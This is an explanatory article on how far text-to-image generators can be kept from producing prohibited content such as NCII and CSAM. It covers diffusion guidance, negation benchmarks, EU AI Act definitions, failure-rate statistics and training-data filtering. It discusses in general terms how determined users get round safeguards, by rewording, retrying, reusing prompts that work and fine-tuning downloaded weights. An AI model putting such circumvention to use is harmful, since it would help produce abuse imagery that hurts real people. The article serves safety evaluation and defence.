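# Controllability of image generators: what it takes to reliably prevent specified content

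## What controllability means and how image generators work

A text-to-image generator is a machine-learning system that produces a picture from a written description, the prompt. These systems reached the general public in 2022 with DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. People use them for illustration, advertising and design, and some use them to make pictures that harm others or break the law. Providers (the companies or people who put a generator on the market or into service) therefore commonly say that their systems will not make certain things. Typical examples are copyrighted characters, child sexual abuse material (CSAM, which includes wholly synthetic pictures) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which is intimate or sexual imagery of an identifiable person made or shared without that person's consent.

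A company that says "our generator will not make X" might mean only that its terms of use forbid X. It might also mean that the service blocks most requests for X, or that the underlying model can no longer draw X, whoever runs it and however they ask. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and the weakest can be true when the strongest is false. Outsiders can check a claim only if it specifies the prohibited content, the conditions of use and the failure rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the content anyway. Controllability here means the ability to keep a generator from producing specified content under stated conditions of use and within a stated failure rate.

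### Steering and preventing

Research on "controllable generation" mostly concerns steering rather than prevention. Steering means getting the system to produce what a user asks for, such as three cups on the left side of a table. The user can try again after a failure, so one good picture in four attempts may be enough. In prevention, the developer tries to keep a certain kind of picture from appearing for any user, including users who work hard to get it, and one such picture in ten thousand attempts may be too many. The two aims can conflict, because a model that follows prompts more faithfully also follows prohibited prompts more faithfully unless something stops it.

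Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, gave the steering sense a formal definition, borrowed from control theory, and it turns out to be useful for prevention as well. They treat the generator as a closed box. It begins in a starting state $s$ (the conversation so far, or a blank), a user supplies inputs $u$ from some set $U$ (prompts, in their experiments), and a measurement $y$ records one property of the result, such as the number of cars in the picture. The reachable set after $t$ turns is

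$$R(s,U,t)=\{\tilde y : \text{some inputs } u_0,\dots,u_{t-1}\in U \text{ give } y_t=\tilde y\}.$$

The system is controllable on a set of outcomes $Y'$ if, for some $t$, the reachable set equals $Y'$ from every starting state. A large reachable set is useful for steering, but prevention requires that the set contain no prohibited outcomes, whatever the starting state or input. A generator that is controllable over the whole range of some measurement therefore excludes nothing in that range.

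Nobody can calculate the reachable set of a real model, so Cheng and colleagues estimate it by sampling. With $N$ possible outcomes, they prove that

$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

random samples from one starting state will contain, with confidence $1-\delta$, every outcome whose probability is at least $p$. For two outcomes, safe and unsafe, with $p$ at 1% and 95% confidence, the formula gives 368 samples. The theorem needs no knowledge of the model's insides, which makes it attractive for auditors. But outcomes rarer than $p$ drop out of the account, and the guarantee holds only for the mix of prompts that the tester sampled. Cheng and colleagues state this second limit themselves. It matters more for prevention than for steering, because a person who is after prohibited content does not draw prompts at random from the tester's list.

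Their results for image models were poor even on easy tasks. In one, the prompt asked for a white background and between 0 and 20 objects of one of 80 everyday kinds, and an object detector counted what appeared. Counts from the best model, labelled FLUX-s, rose with the number requested (correlations above 0.9), but for the median kind of object they were off by 3.52 on average. Models did worse at placing an object in a named corner, tending to put it in the centre. The paper is not quite consistent on colour saturation. The main text calls it uncontrollable, while the appendix reports that two models could reach the entire range, with almost no correlation between the saturation requested and the saturation delivered. The main text is presumably referring to that lack of correlation. Prevention depends on whether any prompt can produce an outcome, which is a separate question from whether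 the outcome follows the prompt. None of these experiments tried to keep anything out of a picture.

### From noise to picture

Most recent image generators are diffusion models or close relatives. A diffusion model learns from a very large number of captioned images that developers collect from the web. A text encoder turns each caption into vectors, lists of numbers that represent its meaning. The text encoder in early versions of Stable Diffusion is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to give matching texts and images similar vectors. To save computation, many systems work on a compressed version of the image and expand it at the end. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced this approach in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021).

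Training consists of spoiling pictures and learning to repair them. Maleki and Pourmoazemi (2025), in *Diffusion Models*, write the spoiled picture at step $t$ as

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $x_0$ is the original picture, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows, so that late steps are almost pure noise. A network called the denoiser receives $x_t$, the step number and the encoded caption, and predicts $\epsilon$. Training adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, to make the prediction error smaller, over and over, across the whole collection.

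The program starts from pure noise, uses the denoiser to predict the noise, removes part of it, and repeats this for a few to about fifty steps to generate a picture. Coarse layout appears first and detail later. The starting noise depends on a number called the seed. The same prompt with another seed gives a different picture, sometimes a very different one, so a prompt that produced something harmless once may produce something prohibited on the next try. One harmless picture per prompt is therefore weak evidence, and claims about a generator should be about how often it produces prohibited content.

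The prompt influences the picture through cross-attention. At each step, the model computes a weight for every word of the prompt in each region of the picture, which determines how much information from that word the region receives. *A-STAR* (2023) includes a picture of a cat and a bird in which the weights for each animal's word are concentrated where that animal appears.

Cross-attention alone often follows the prompt too loosely, and so generators add a step called classifier-free guidance. At each step the denoiser makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and the program combines them:

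$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x,t) + w\,[\epsilon(x,t,c)-\epsilon(x,t)].$$

Here $x$ is the noisy picture, $t$ the step, $c$ the encoded prompt, $\epsilon(x,t)$ the noise predicted without the prompt, $\epsilon(x,t,c)$ the noise predicted with it, and $\hat\epsilon$ the prediction the program uses. The guidance scale is $w$. At $w=0$ the prompt has no effect, at $w=1$ it has its ordinary effect, and above 1 the program exaggerates its effect. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a scale of 7.5 to generate their general test pictures in *VisualErase*. One network can make both predictions because training sometimes replaces the caption with an empty token, as Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans proposed in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022).

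The formula steers the image towards whatever the prompt describes and has no term for what the developer forbids. It also contains $\epsilon(x,t)$, which lets the model generate images without a prompt. Cutting the link between a word and its picture does not by itself remove this ability. This is Xiang and colleagues' main criticism of earlier methods of concept erasure (changing a trained model so that it no longer depicts a chosen thing).

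### Newer designs, edited photographs and altered models

In *NegT2IBench*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) tested eleven open model configurations. Only the two oldest use the original type of diffusion network. Seven are transformers, the architecture behind language models, and many of these train by flow matching, in which the network learns the direction from noise to picture instead of learning to predict the noise. Maleki and Pourmoazemi show that the two methods are mathematically close, since straight-line flows reproduce a standard diffusion sampler up to a change in timing. Many of these transformers process words and picture patches in the same attention layers, so a control built for the cross-attention in older models may not work on them. The remaining two, Janus-Pro and BLIP3-o NEXT, are closer to the generators inside chat models. A system of this type can produce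 a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces text, or combine that with diffusion. Companies disclose little about the generators in their chat products, but chat clearly changes prevention, because a user may spread a request over several messages, none of which describes the prohibited picture on its own.

When a user uploads a photograph to edit, the program either starts from that picture with noise added or regenerates only a marked area and leaves the other pixels alone. The person's likeness then comes from the upload. A model that never saw a private individual in training can still produce an altered picture of her, and neither cleaning the training data nor erasing names from the model will prevent it.

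The model can also change after release. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. Xiang and colleagues used only 50 pairs of images and 1,000 updates to retrain Stable Diffusion 1.4 not to depict one celebrity. The same technique can add a person, an object or a style that the model could not draw before. Fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights, which some developers publish. Podell, English and colleagues (2023) write in *SDXL* that Stability AI released that model's weights to promote open research and transparency. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters and can fine-tune it. A hosted service runs on the provider's own computers, so the provider controls both the filters and any fine-tuning.

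### Why prevention is hard

A concept is anything an image generator can depict on request. The generator has no list of concepts from which a developer could delete one, because the training data shaped all the parameters together. To remove Van Gogh's style, Xiang and colleagues allowed 93.5 million parameters to be retrained, covering every projection in the model's attention layers. This number reflects their choice of method and does not show that the style occupied all of those parameters, but it gives an idea of how much more removal can involve than deleting an entry.

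The same parameters also help produce permitted content, so retraining against one concept can damage others. Xiang and colleagues added a separate term to their training objective to preserve the rest of the model. Leaving the concept out of the training data would avoid the need for such retraining, but they note that exhaustive filtering remains difficult at web scale.

Even perfect filtering would not stop a generator from combining permitted concepts into prohibited content. Generators are useful because they can combine things that never appeared together in training, and this ability is not limited to harmless combinations. A model that can draw children and adult nudity has learned the concepts that make up CSAM, even if its training data contained none. Similarly, a copyrighted character is an arrangement of shapes and colours that are each permissible on their own. Because the prohibited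 content often lies in the combination, a developer who removes one of the concepts to prevent it also loses a great deal that the specification allows.

### Writing "without X" in the prompt

One simple idea is to add a prohibition, such as "no logos" or "without weapons", to every prompt. Two benchmarks from 2026 show that this achieves little.

Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, paired prompts that ask for something with prompts that exclude it. In one pair, the first prompt puts an ambulance on a country road and the second says that there is not an ambulance on the road. All three open models drew the ambulance both times. Human judges still saw the excluded thing or property in 87.3% of the pictures that two open models made from negated prompts. The study also used an automated score, on which 1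 means that a model always obeys the negation and 0 means that the negation has no effect. The open models scored at most 0.038, while OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored about 0.09. Those two still scored higher when compared on identical prompts, but the human judges saw none of their pictures. The automated score agreed only weakly with the judges on individual cases, and it can be low because the detectors missed the thing in both pictures. The 87.3% figure is therefore more reliable, but it covers only two models and harmless subjects.

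Elfatairy and colleagues asked a narrower question, whether a model can draw a named object without a particular property or relation, as in "a non-red cup". Nine of their eleven configurations did worse on one negated statement than on one positive statement. For colour, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 31.3%. This is somewhat better than ignoring the word "non", since a model that did so would usually draw a red cup and pass at most about 15% of the negated colour prompts. It is unknown how many of the passes were luck, because the benchmark has no control prompt that leaves the colour out, a test Elfatairy and colleagues leave to future work. Of all failed statements, 41.5% failed because the picture showed what the prompt had excluded. Swapping in a text encoder trained to register negation raised the overall accuracy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 14.5% to 14.9%.

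Many interfaces offer a separate negative-prompt field. The program typically replaces $\epsilon(x,t)$ in the guidance formula with the prediction for the unwanted text, so that each step moves away from it. This can help, and it doesn't require the model to interpret a negation such as "no" or "without". However, the strength of the effect is adjustable, the unwanted content may still appear, and a user who controls the field can leave it empty. Neither benchmark's main results measure this method.

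A developer who wants more than this has to act elsewhere. Safeguards, the measures meant to prevent prohibited content, can work on:

- the training data, before the model learns from it;
- the weights, by retraining or editing the model;
- the generation process, while the picture forms;
- the prompt and any uploaded image, before generation starts;
- the output, before the user sees it;
- the account, by limiting or closing access for people who misuse the service.

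When a developer publishes a model for download, only the controls applied to its training data and weights remain with it, and anyone who downloads it can fine-tune it again.

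## Specifying the content and the acceptable failure rate

Before choosing among these safeguards, a developer has to decide what would count as a failure. A tester can't measure a failure rate for "We do not allow sexual deepfakes" because it doesn't define what to count. A testable rule for a photo-editing app might be that when users upload a photograph of a clothed adult and ask in English for a nude version, fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests returns a realistic picture in which at least two of three trained reviewers see an intimate part. This rule specifies the content, the kind of request, the unit of counting (a request, rather than an image or a user), the judges and the limit, so two testers who follow it should get similar results. It doesn't cover other languages or requests spread over several messages. It also leaves out whether the person in the photograph agreed, which the reviewers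 would have no way of knowing.

### Three kinds of target

A single cartoon character is the easiest content to specify. The developer can attach reference pictures, and reviewers can compare each output with them. Some cases still need a ruling, such as a person in the character's costume, or a figure with the same hat and colours but a different face. A page of examples can settle most of these cases.

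Nudity and violence are harder to specify, because no set of reference pictures can define their boundaries. Reviewers will disagree about whether marble statues, breastfeeding and sheer fabric count as nudity, and whether surgery, boxing and paintings of battles count as violence. A developer can list body parts or injuries and add a few hundred labeled examples, but some disagreement will remain, which limits what a test can show. If reviewers disagree on 2 pictures in 100, a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 depends mostly on who settles those cases. The specification should therefore include a tie-breaking rule, and testers should publish how often they used it.

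Other prohibitions depend on facts outside the picture, such as a real person's consent, a depicted person's age or a copyright licence. A nude portrait may be lawful because the sitter agreed to it, while an identical file would be abuse if she had not. A classifier (a model that sorts prompts or images into categories such as allowed and prohibited) that receives only pixels must give identical files the same answer. If the person did not consent in a share $\pi$ of the situations that could produce a given picture, any rule based on the picture alone is wrong in at least $\min(\pi,1-\pi)$ of those situations. More training data or a larger classifier won't lower this minimum, because the picture doesn't show whether the person consented.

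A copyright licence works the same way. The owner of a character may order a picture of it from a service that ought to refuse everyone else. Age is slightly different, because only real people have a date of birth. Appearance reveals a real person's age only roughly, and a 17-year-old may look 25. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, the international association of hotlines that take reports of such material, points out that synthetic material need not originate from any photograph or video of a child. When it doesn't, there is no true age to look up, and a rule can only refer to how old the person appears.

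A developer can deal with a missing fact by collecting it, for example by requiring a consent record before the system makes certain edits to a photograph. The developer can also replace the fact with something reviewers can see, for example by prohibiting all realistic nudity in edited photographs, regardless of consent. The replacement is much easier to test, but the service will then refuse some people who are entitled to the picture.

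### The EU definition as an example

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two points to Article 5(1) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Point (ba) covers non-consensual intimate material and point (bb) covers CSAM. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. Their content definitions are detailed enough that they can serve as a specification by themselves, although whether a provider has broken the law also depends on its safeguards.

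A picture meets the definition in point (ba) when:

- it is realistic;
- it depicts an identifiable natural person;
- it shows that person's intimate parts, or shows the person engaged in sexually explicit activities;
- the person has not given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" for that generation or manipulation.

Recital 12, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, explains these terms. It lists the intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. A depiction is realistic if it shows the person's face, voice or body in a credible, lifelike way, even if the setting is absurd or the depiction does not fully match how the person looks. Allowing for a mismatch matters because a system that "undresses" a photograph has to invent the body. Consent has to cover the particular generation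 or manipulation, so agreeing to pose for the original photograph is not enough.

The recital devotes about as much space to exclusions as to the definition. In April 2026, while the ban was still a proposal, *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a policy brief from AlgorithmWatch, supported it but warned that legislators must design it to avoid catching legitimate uses. The final text excludes nudes that depict no identifiable person, partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts, and cartoonish or physically impossible bodies. Article 5(1b) also exempts edits to existing intimate material that neither increase the exposure nor change the nature of the sexual activity.

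Point (bb) takes its definition from Directive 2011/93/EU, which defines a child as anyone under 18. Regardless of consent, the directive covers material that visually depicts a child in real or simulated sexually explicit conduct, and depictions of a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes. Both categories include "any person appearing to be a child", so the picture need not show a real or identifiable child.

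Applied to some borderline cases, the two points give these results:

| Case | Result | Fact needed from outside the picture |
|---|---|---|
| A photograph of a clothed adult, edited to show her in an opaque swimsuit | Outside (ba) if the swimsuit covers every listed part. A cut that exposes the buttocks brings it inside unless she consented. | Consent, if the cut is revealing |
| A realistic nude of a well-known actor standing on Mars | Inside (ba) without consent. The unreal setting makes no difference. | Identity and consent |
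| A realistic nude of an invented adult | Outside (ba) | Whether the face belongs to a real person |
| A nude cartoon of an adult politician with a cartoonish face and body | Outside (ba) | None |
| An existing intimate photograph of an adult with a new background | Outside (ba) if exposure and activity stay the same | The original, for comparison |
| A medical simulation that exposes an adult patient's breasts | Outside (ba) with explicit consent, or in exceptional medical use when the patient cannot consent | Consent, or the medical circumstances |
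| A realistic, sexually explicit picture of an invented person who appears to be a child | Inside (bb), unless national law provides a defence | Whether such a defence applies |

A reviewer can settle only the politician and opaque swimsuit cases by looking at the output. In most of the other cases, the reviewer needs to know who the person is, what she agreed to, or what the picture looked like before the edit. An uploaded photograph gives the provider good reason to suppose that the person is real, but it is not evidence of consent. For systems intended to make intimate material, Recital 12 calls for distribution arrangements that allow "the reliable collection and demonstration of consent".

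The wording also leaves some cases open, such as a lifelike face on a cartoon body. The recital describes realism in terms of face, voice or body but excludes cartoonish depictions only of the body. Recital 12 also has no test for "identifiable", and an invented face may resemble someone by chance. The exclusion for cartoons belongs to point (ba) and does not automatically apply to (bb). The directive requires realism in only one part of its definition, so a provider would be unwise to assume that drawn material is outside it. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply, with comments open until 8 January 2027, and these may settle some of the open cases.

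A provider can also prohibit more than the law does. Few people would want a stranger to edit a photograph to show them in a swimsuit, opaque or not, and a rule against all edits that remove clothing from an uploaded photograph would be simpler to test than the legal definition. The case for a wider rule is even stronger for minors, because reviewers would not have to decide exactly where the directive's definition ends.

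### Which failure rate?

Once the content is fixed, the next choice is which attempts to count, and this can change the result by orders of magnitude. Let $q$ be the share of all requests that ask for prohibited content, $r_p$ the failure rate on those requests, and $r_o$ the rate at which ordinary requests produce prohibited content by accident. The average over all use is

$$r_{\text{all}} = q\,r_p + (1-q)\,r_o.$$

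Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is prohibited, that the service fulfils 20% of those, and that permitted requests never produce prohibited content. The average failure rate is then 0.02%, so the provider could truthfully advertise that 99.98% of requests produce nothing prohibited, although one in five prohibited requests succeeds. Judging the safeguards therefore requires $r_p$, the failure rate on prohibited requests, which is 20% here. The average is still worth reporting because it relates to the total number of pictures and counts cases where ordinary users receive prohibited content they didn't ask for.

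Neither number describes a determined user, who rewords requests, learns from refusals and keeps going. For that user the relevant quantity is the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts under the best available strategy:

$$W_k = \max_{a\in A}\ \Pr(\text{at least one prohibited picture in } k \text{ attempts} \mid a),$$

where $A$ is the set of strategies that the specification covers. Random testing estimates averages. It cannot put a ceiling on a maximum, because the best strategy may be one that nobody on the testing team tried. Short of a mathematical proof that covers every input in a defined set, a tester can report only the strongest strategy found and the effort spent looking for it.

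The choice of $A$ is part of the specification. No provider could meet a specification that covered "any user, using any method", because that would include people who rebuild the system from its parts. In recital 12, the European Union set a limit by telling providers to consider reasonably foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification". This would cover rewording and retrying, but it is less clear how much work counts as significant. Neither the article nor the recital sets a number for any of the three rates.

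The provider therefore has to set an acceptable failure rate, and can start from the number of prohibited pictures it would tolerate. If it expects one million prohibited requests a year and would tolerate ten pictures, $r_p$ must be at most 1 in 100,000. Ten pictures of a cartoon character might be acceptable, since the character's owner can have them removed and claim damages. For CSAM the tolerable number is zero, but testing cannot demonstrate a rate of zero, so the provider can only commit to a limit it can test and to correcting every failure it finds.

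### How many clean tests are enough

Surgeons have faced the same problem when reporting a series of operations with no deaths or complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminds them that such events may still happen, and recommends the rule of three, a simple formula from the statistician Hanley. If none of $n$ tests fails, and $n$ is above 30, then with 95% confidence the true failure rate is at most about $3/n$.

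The derivation takes two lines. If each test fails with probability $p$, the chance that all $n$ come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still give a clean series 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Some statisticians use a stricter convention. A note from the University of York replaces 0.05 with 0.025, as is usual for a two-sided interval, which raises the limit to about $3.7/n$. Cheng and colleagues' 368 samples for a rate of 1% match this convention, while the rule of three would require about 300. Anyone who publishes a limit should state which convention they used.

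With 3,000 clean tests, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. At that rate, one million prohibited requests would produce about 1,000 prohibited pictures. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 tests are too few to show it. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean tests. At ten seconds per output, a person would need more than 8,000 hours to check them, or about four years of full-time work. Testing for very low failure rates therefore depends on automated judges, which also make errors.

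If 1 test in 3,000 fails, the 95% limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.16%. A developer who fixes that failure and reruns the same 3,000 prompts cannot go back to claiming 0.1%, because the system has now been repaired against those prompts and they no longer sample what users might send. The developer would have to test new prompts to support a new claim.

Testing many kinds of content requires more tests of each kind to keep the same overall confidence. If a service's true failure rate is exactly at the limit in each of 20 categories, and each category is tested separately at 95% confidence, the service has a 64% chance of passing in at least one category by luck. To have 95% confidence in all 20 limits together, a tester can divide the allowed 5% error evenly among them. The limit for each category then becomes $\ln(20/0.05)/n$, or about $6/n$, so each category needs about twice as many clean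 tests.

### What retries do

A failure rate per attempt says little about what a persistent user can get. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. At $p=0.1\%$ and $k=1{,}000$,

$$1-0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

So a service with no failures in 3,000 tests may still give a persistent user a better than even chance of getting the prohibited content. The table uses the rule-of-three limit as the true failure rate, which is the highest rate still plausible after each series of tests without a failure.

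| Clean tests | Limit on the failure rate | Pictures per million prohibited requests | Chance of success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 9.5% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | 0.1% |

A user who makes 1,000 attempts has less than a 5% chance of getting the specified content only if the failure rate per attempt is under about 1 in 19,500. Showing this takes roughly 58,000 tests without a failure. Limiting attempts requires less testing. At a failure rate of 0.1% per attempt, a user whose account closes after 20 attempts has a 2% chance of getting the content, provided that they can't open another account.

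### What breaks the arithmetic

According to O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business*, the rule of three requires independent events, two possible outcomes and a constant probability. For an image generator, this means meeting three requirements, each of which can fail badly: one test's result must not predict another's, the test prompts must represent the requests covered by the claim, and the judge must sort outputs correctly.

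**Independence.** Suppose that a tester writes 30 prompts and generates 100 pictures from each with different seeds. This gives 3,000 pictures, but if a prompt that fails once tends to fail again, they contain much less information than 3,000 separate prompts would. In the extreme case, where all the pictures from a prompt share the same result, the tester has run only 30 tests and the limit is close to 10%. For intermediate cases survey statisticians use an effective sample size,

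$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of pictures per prompt and $\rho$ measures how strongly their results agree. Even a modest $\rho$ of 0.1 reduces 3,000 pictures to about 275 effective tests, with a limit of about 1.1%. Since a clean series gives no way to estimate $\rho$, it is safer to use many prompts and few seeds.

Dependence changes the retry calculation too. If 1 prompt in 1,000 always works and the rest never do, the average rate is still 0.1%, but repeating a failed prompt is useless. A user who tries 1,000 different prompts still has the 63% chance from the formula, and once one works, he can use it to get a prohibited picture every time and tell others how. The formula therefore overestimates the risk from a user who repeats one prompt and underestimates the risk from one who learns which prompts work.

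**Representative prompts.** Like Cheng and colleagues' guarantee, the limit holds only for the mix of prompts sampled. Prompts that a team wrote in English in one week may be very different from what users send in other languages, with uploaded photographs or over a long chat. Real requests also change as users learn what the service refuses. A provider can sample from its own logs of refused requests, but these cover only what people have tried so far. The limit also assumes a constant probability of failure, so it no longer applies once the model or a filter is updated.

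**An accurate judge.** If the judge recognises only a share $s$ of the prohibited pictures, the limit grows to about $3/(ns)$. With a judge that catches 80%, 3,000 apparently clean tests give a limit of 0.125%. This correction requires an estimate of $s$ on pictures like those the system produces. One cannot assume that $s$ is high, since Gautam and colleagues' automated score agreed only weakly with human judges on individual cases. The worst arrangement is to use the service's own output filter as the judge. The filter has already passed every picture that reaches the user, so it will pass them again and the count will be zero however many prohibited pictures got through. False alarms also matter, because people have to check each one, and a judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless pictures will raise about 15 in 3,000 tests.

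For consent, an estimate of $s$ from pictures alone would be meaningless. The tester has to build consent into the test, for example by using photographs of volunteers who have agreed to the test and including a valid consent record with some requests but not others. CSAM also poses a legal difficulty. Recital 13 includes red-teaming, or adversarial testing, among the legitimate uses that the ban should not prevent, but only where a "without right" defence applies under national law. Depending on the country, a provider may therefore be unable to run the direct test on the content for which it most needs a low limit.

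## Cleaning the training data

A provider that cannot lawfully test its finished model for CSAM can still try to keep such material out of the training data. Filtering is the earliest control available, but it is hard to revise, because a developer who filtered too little or too much may have to train the model again.

### The usual steps

Developers usually start with hash matching. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images. A program computes the hash of every picture in the training data and removes any picture whose hash is on a list, so nobody has to look at the material. The method can't find abuse images that nobody has reported.

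Classifiers can find unreported pictures. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how staff wrote a specification for violent and sexual images, gathered a few hundred examples and counterexamples of each, and trained a classifier on them. People then labelled pictures that the classifier had flagged, most of them harmless, to reduce false alarms. They also labelled pictures similar to examples it had missed. OpenAI set the final threshold to catch as much as possible, and the filters removed about 5% of the dataset, although most of those pictures broke no rule. It accepted this loss because teaching a model something later is easier than making it forget.

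Captions offer more clues, but they are crude. A program that searches for the letters "brat" will also flag "celebration". *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding pictures of children, clothed or not, in two collections of captioned images. The best method that used only captions found 59% of them in one collection and 68% in the other. The best that used only the picture found 88% and 86%, and the best combinations found 94% and 92%.

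Human reviewers can check every item only in a small collection. In larger collections, they label examples and settle doubtful cases. Reviewers don't always agree. In the larger of Creţu and colleagues' two test sets, annotators judged whether pictures of people showed a child and disagreed on 63 of 10,000.

### What a good filter leaves behind

Suppose that a collection has $N$ images, that a share $b$ of them show the target, and that a filter finds a share $s$ of the targets and wrongly removes a share $f$ of everything else. Then

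$$\text{targets left} = N\,b\,(1-s), \qquad \text{harmless images lost} = N\,(1-b)\,f.$$

If 1% of one billion training images contain the targeted content, a filter that finds 99% of those images still leaves 100,000 in the data. If it also wrongly removes 2% of the other images, it discards about 20 million harmless ones, or about two for every target removed.

Real filters do worse. Creţu and colleagues ran one filter for identifying children over all of CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, and all of LAION-Face, a collection of web images in which a program had detected a face. The last two columns show the losses of harmless images, calculated from the shares they report.

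| | Worked example | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1 billion | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Share showing the target | 1% | 7% | 12% |
| Share of targets found | 99% | 94% | 87% |
| Targets left | 100,000 | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Harmless images lost | 19.8 million | about 470,000 | about 5.6 million |

The same filter missed twice as large a share of the children in LAION-Face as in CC3M, so a detection rate measured on one collection may not hold for another. Filtering also takes a lot of computing. Filtering LAION-Face took nine days on eight data-centre graphics processors, and a training set for a commercial model can be a hundred times larger.

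### LAION-5B

The non-profit LAION publishes datasets for machine learning. One of them, LAION-5B, was a list of more than 5.8 billion links to captioned pictures on the public web, which developers used to train Stable Diffusion and other models. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). LAION later gave his count as 1,008 links. On the day of the report, LAION withdrew the dataset and said it had developed "rigorous filters" (LAION, 2023).

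The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, followed eight months later. LAION (2024) compared the dataset with 16.2 million hashes from a British and a Canadian child-protection organisation and 3,114 from Thiel. It removed 2,236 matching links, many of them probably dead by then. At least 1,089 of these matched only Thiel's much shorter list. LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit on the suspected links in the original dataset, but that limit can apply only to material on the lists. It concluded that current filters alone cannot guarantee protection at web scale, and recommended that anyone building such a dataset obtain hash lists from expert organisations.

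Random spot checks would almost certainly have missed the problem. A reviewer who opened 10,000 of the 5.8 billion links at random would have had about a 0.4% chance of finding any of the 2,236 bad ones. LAION therefore also removed suspicious material more broadly. One version of Re-LAION-5B leaves out about 65 million entries that had both suspicious keywords and a high score from a classifier for unsafe content. A stricter version leaves out 176 million entries, or 3% of the original, to remove most sexual content.

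Cleaning the list did not change the models already trained on it. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised the new version but called for the withdrawal of "tainted models", and Runway took down an older version of Stable Diffusion. Fortune (2023) reported that Google had already decided in 2022 not to release its Imagen generator, which was built on a LAION dataset, after an audit of the data found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes.

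Thiel could investigate LAION-5B because LAION had published it. Most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot verify their claims about how they cleaned it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scoring of AI developers, found that training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Their average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

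### What filters do to permitted pictures

OpenAI tested its filters for DALL-E 2 by training two versions of an earlier model, GLIDE, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit and graphic content when prompted for it. OpenAI published no failure rate, so the test doesn't show that filtering reliably prevents such content.

Filtering also made the model favour men more strongly. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, while the filtered model drew almost only men. OpenAI checked the captions and found that the filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% but of "man" by only 6%. It suspected that the dataset showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

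OpenAI's remedy was to make some of the remaining pictures count for more in training. If a filter removes half of the cat pictures and three quarters of the dog pictures from a balanced collection, doubling the weight of each remaining dog restores the balance. To do this without listing categories by hand, OpenAI drew equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and trained another classifier to guess which dataset a picture $x$ came from. Each picture then received the weight

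$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}.$$

If the classifier gives a picture a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered dataset, the picture gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak so that it would learn broad categories instead of relearning exactly what the filters had removed.

After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within about 1% of their original values, and the model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased prompts OpenAI had already found. OpenAI acknowledges that word counts in captions are only a rough proxy for what a model draws. Reweighting also can't restore a kind of picture that the filter removed completely. The problem came up again with the next model, and OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* again mentions sexualised images of women in datasets and possible bias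 in the filter.

The filter used for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, removed too much. Its developers left out training images that a classifier for unsafe content had given high scores. Many users complained that the model had become worse at drawing people, and within weeks Stability AI released version 2.1 with a looser filter, acknowledging that the first one had removed too many pictures of people. Version 2.0 also had a new text encoder, so not every complaint was about the filter. Creţu and colleagues note that later studies still obtained sexually explicit pictures from the 2.x models, so filtering did not completely prevent them.

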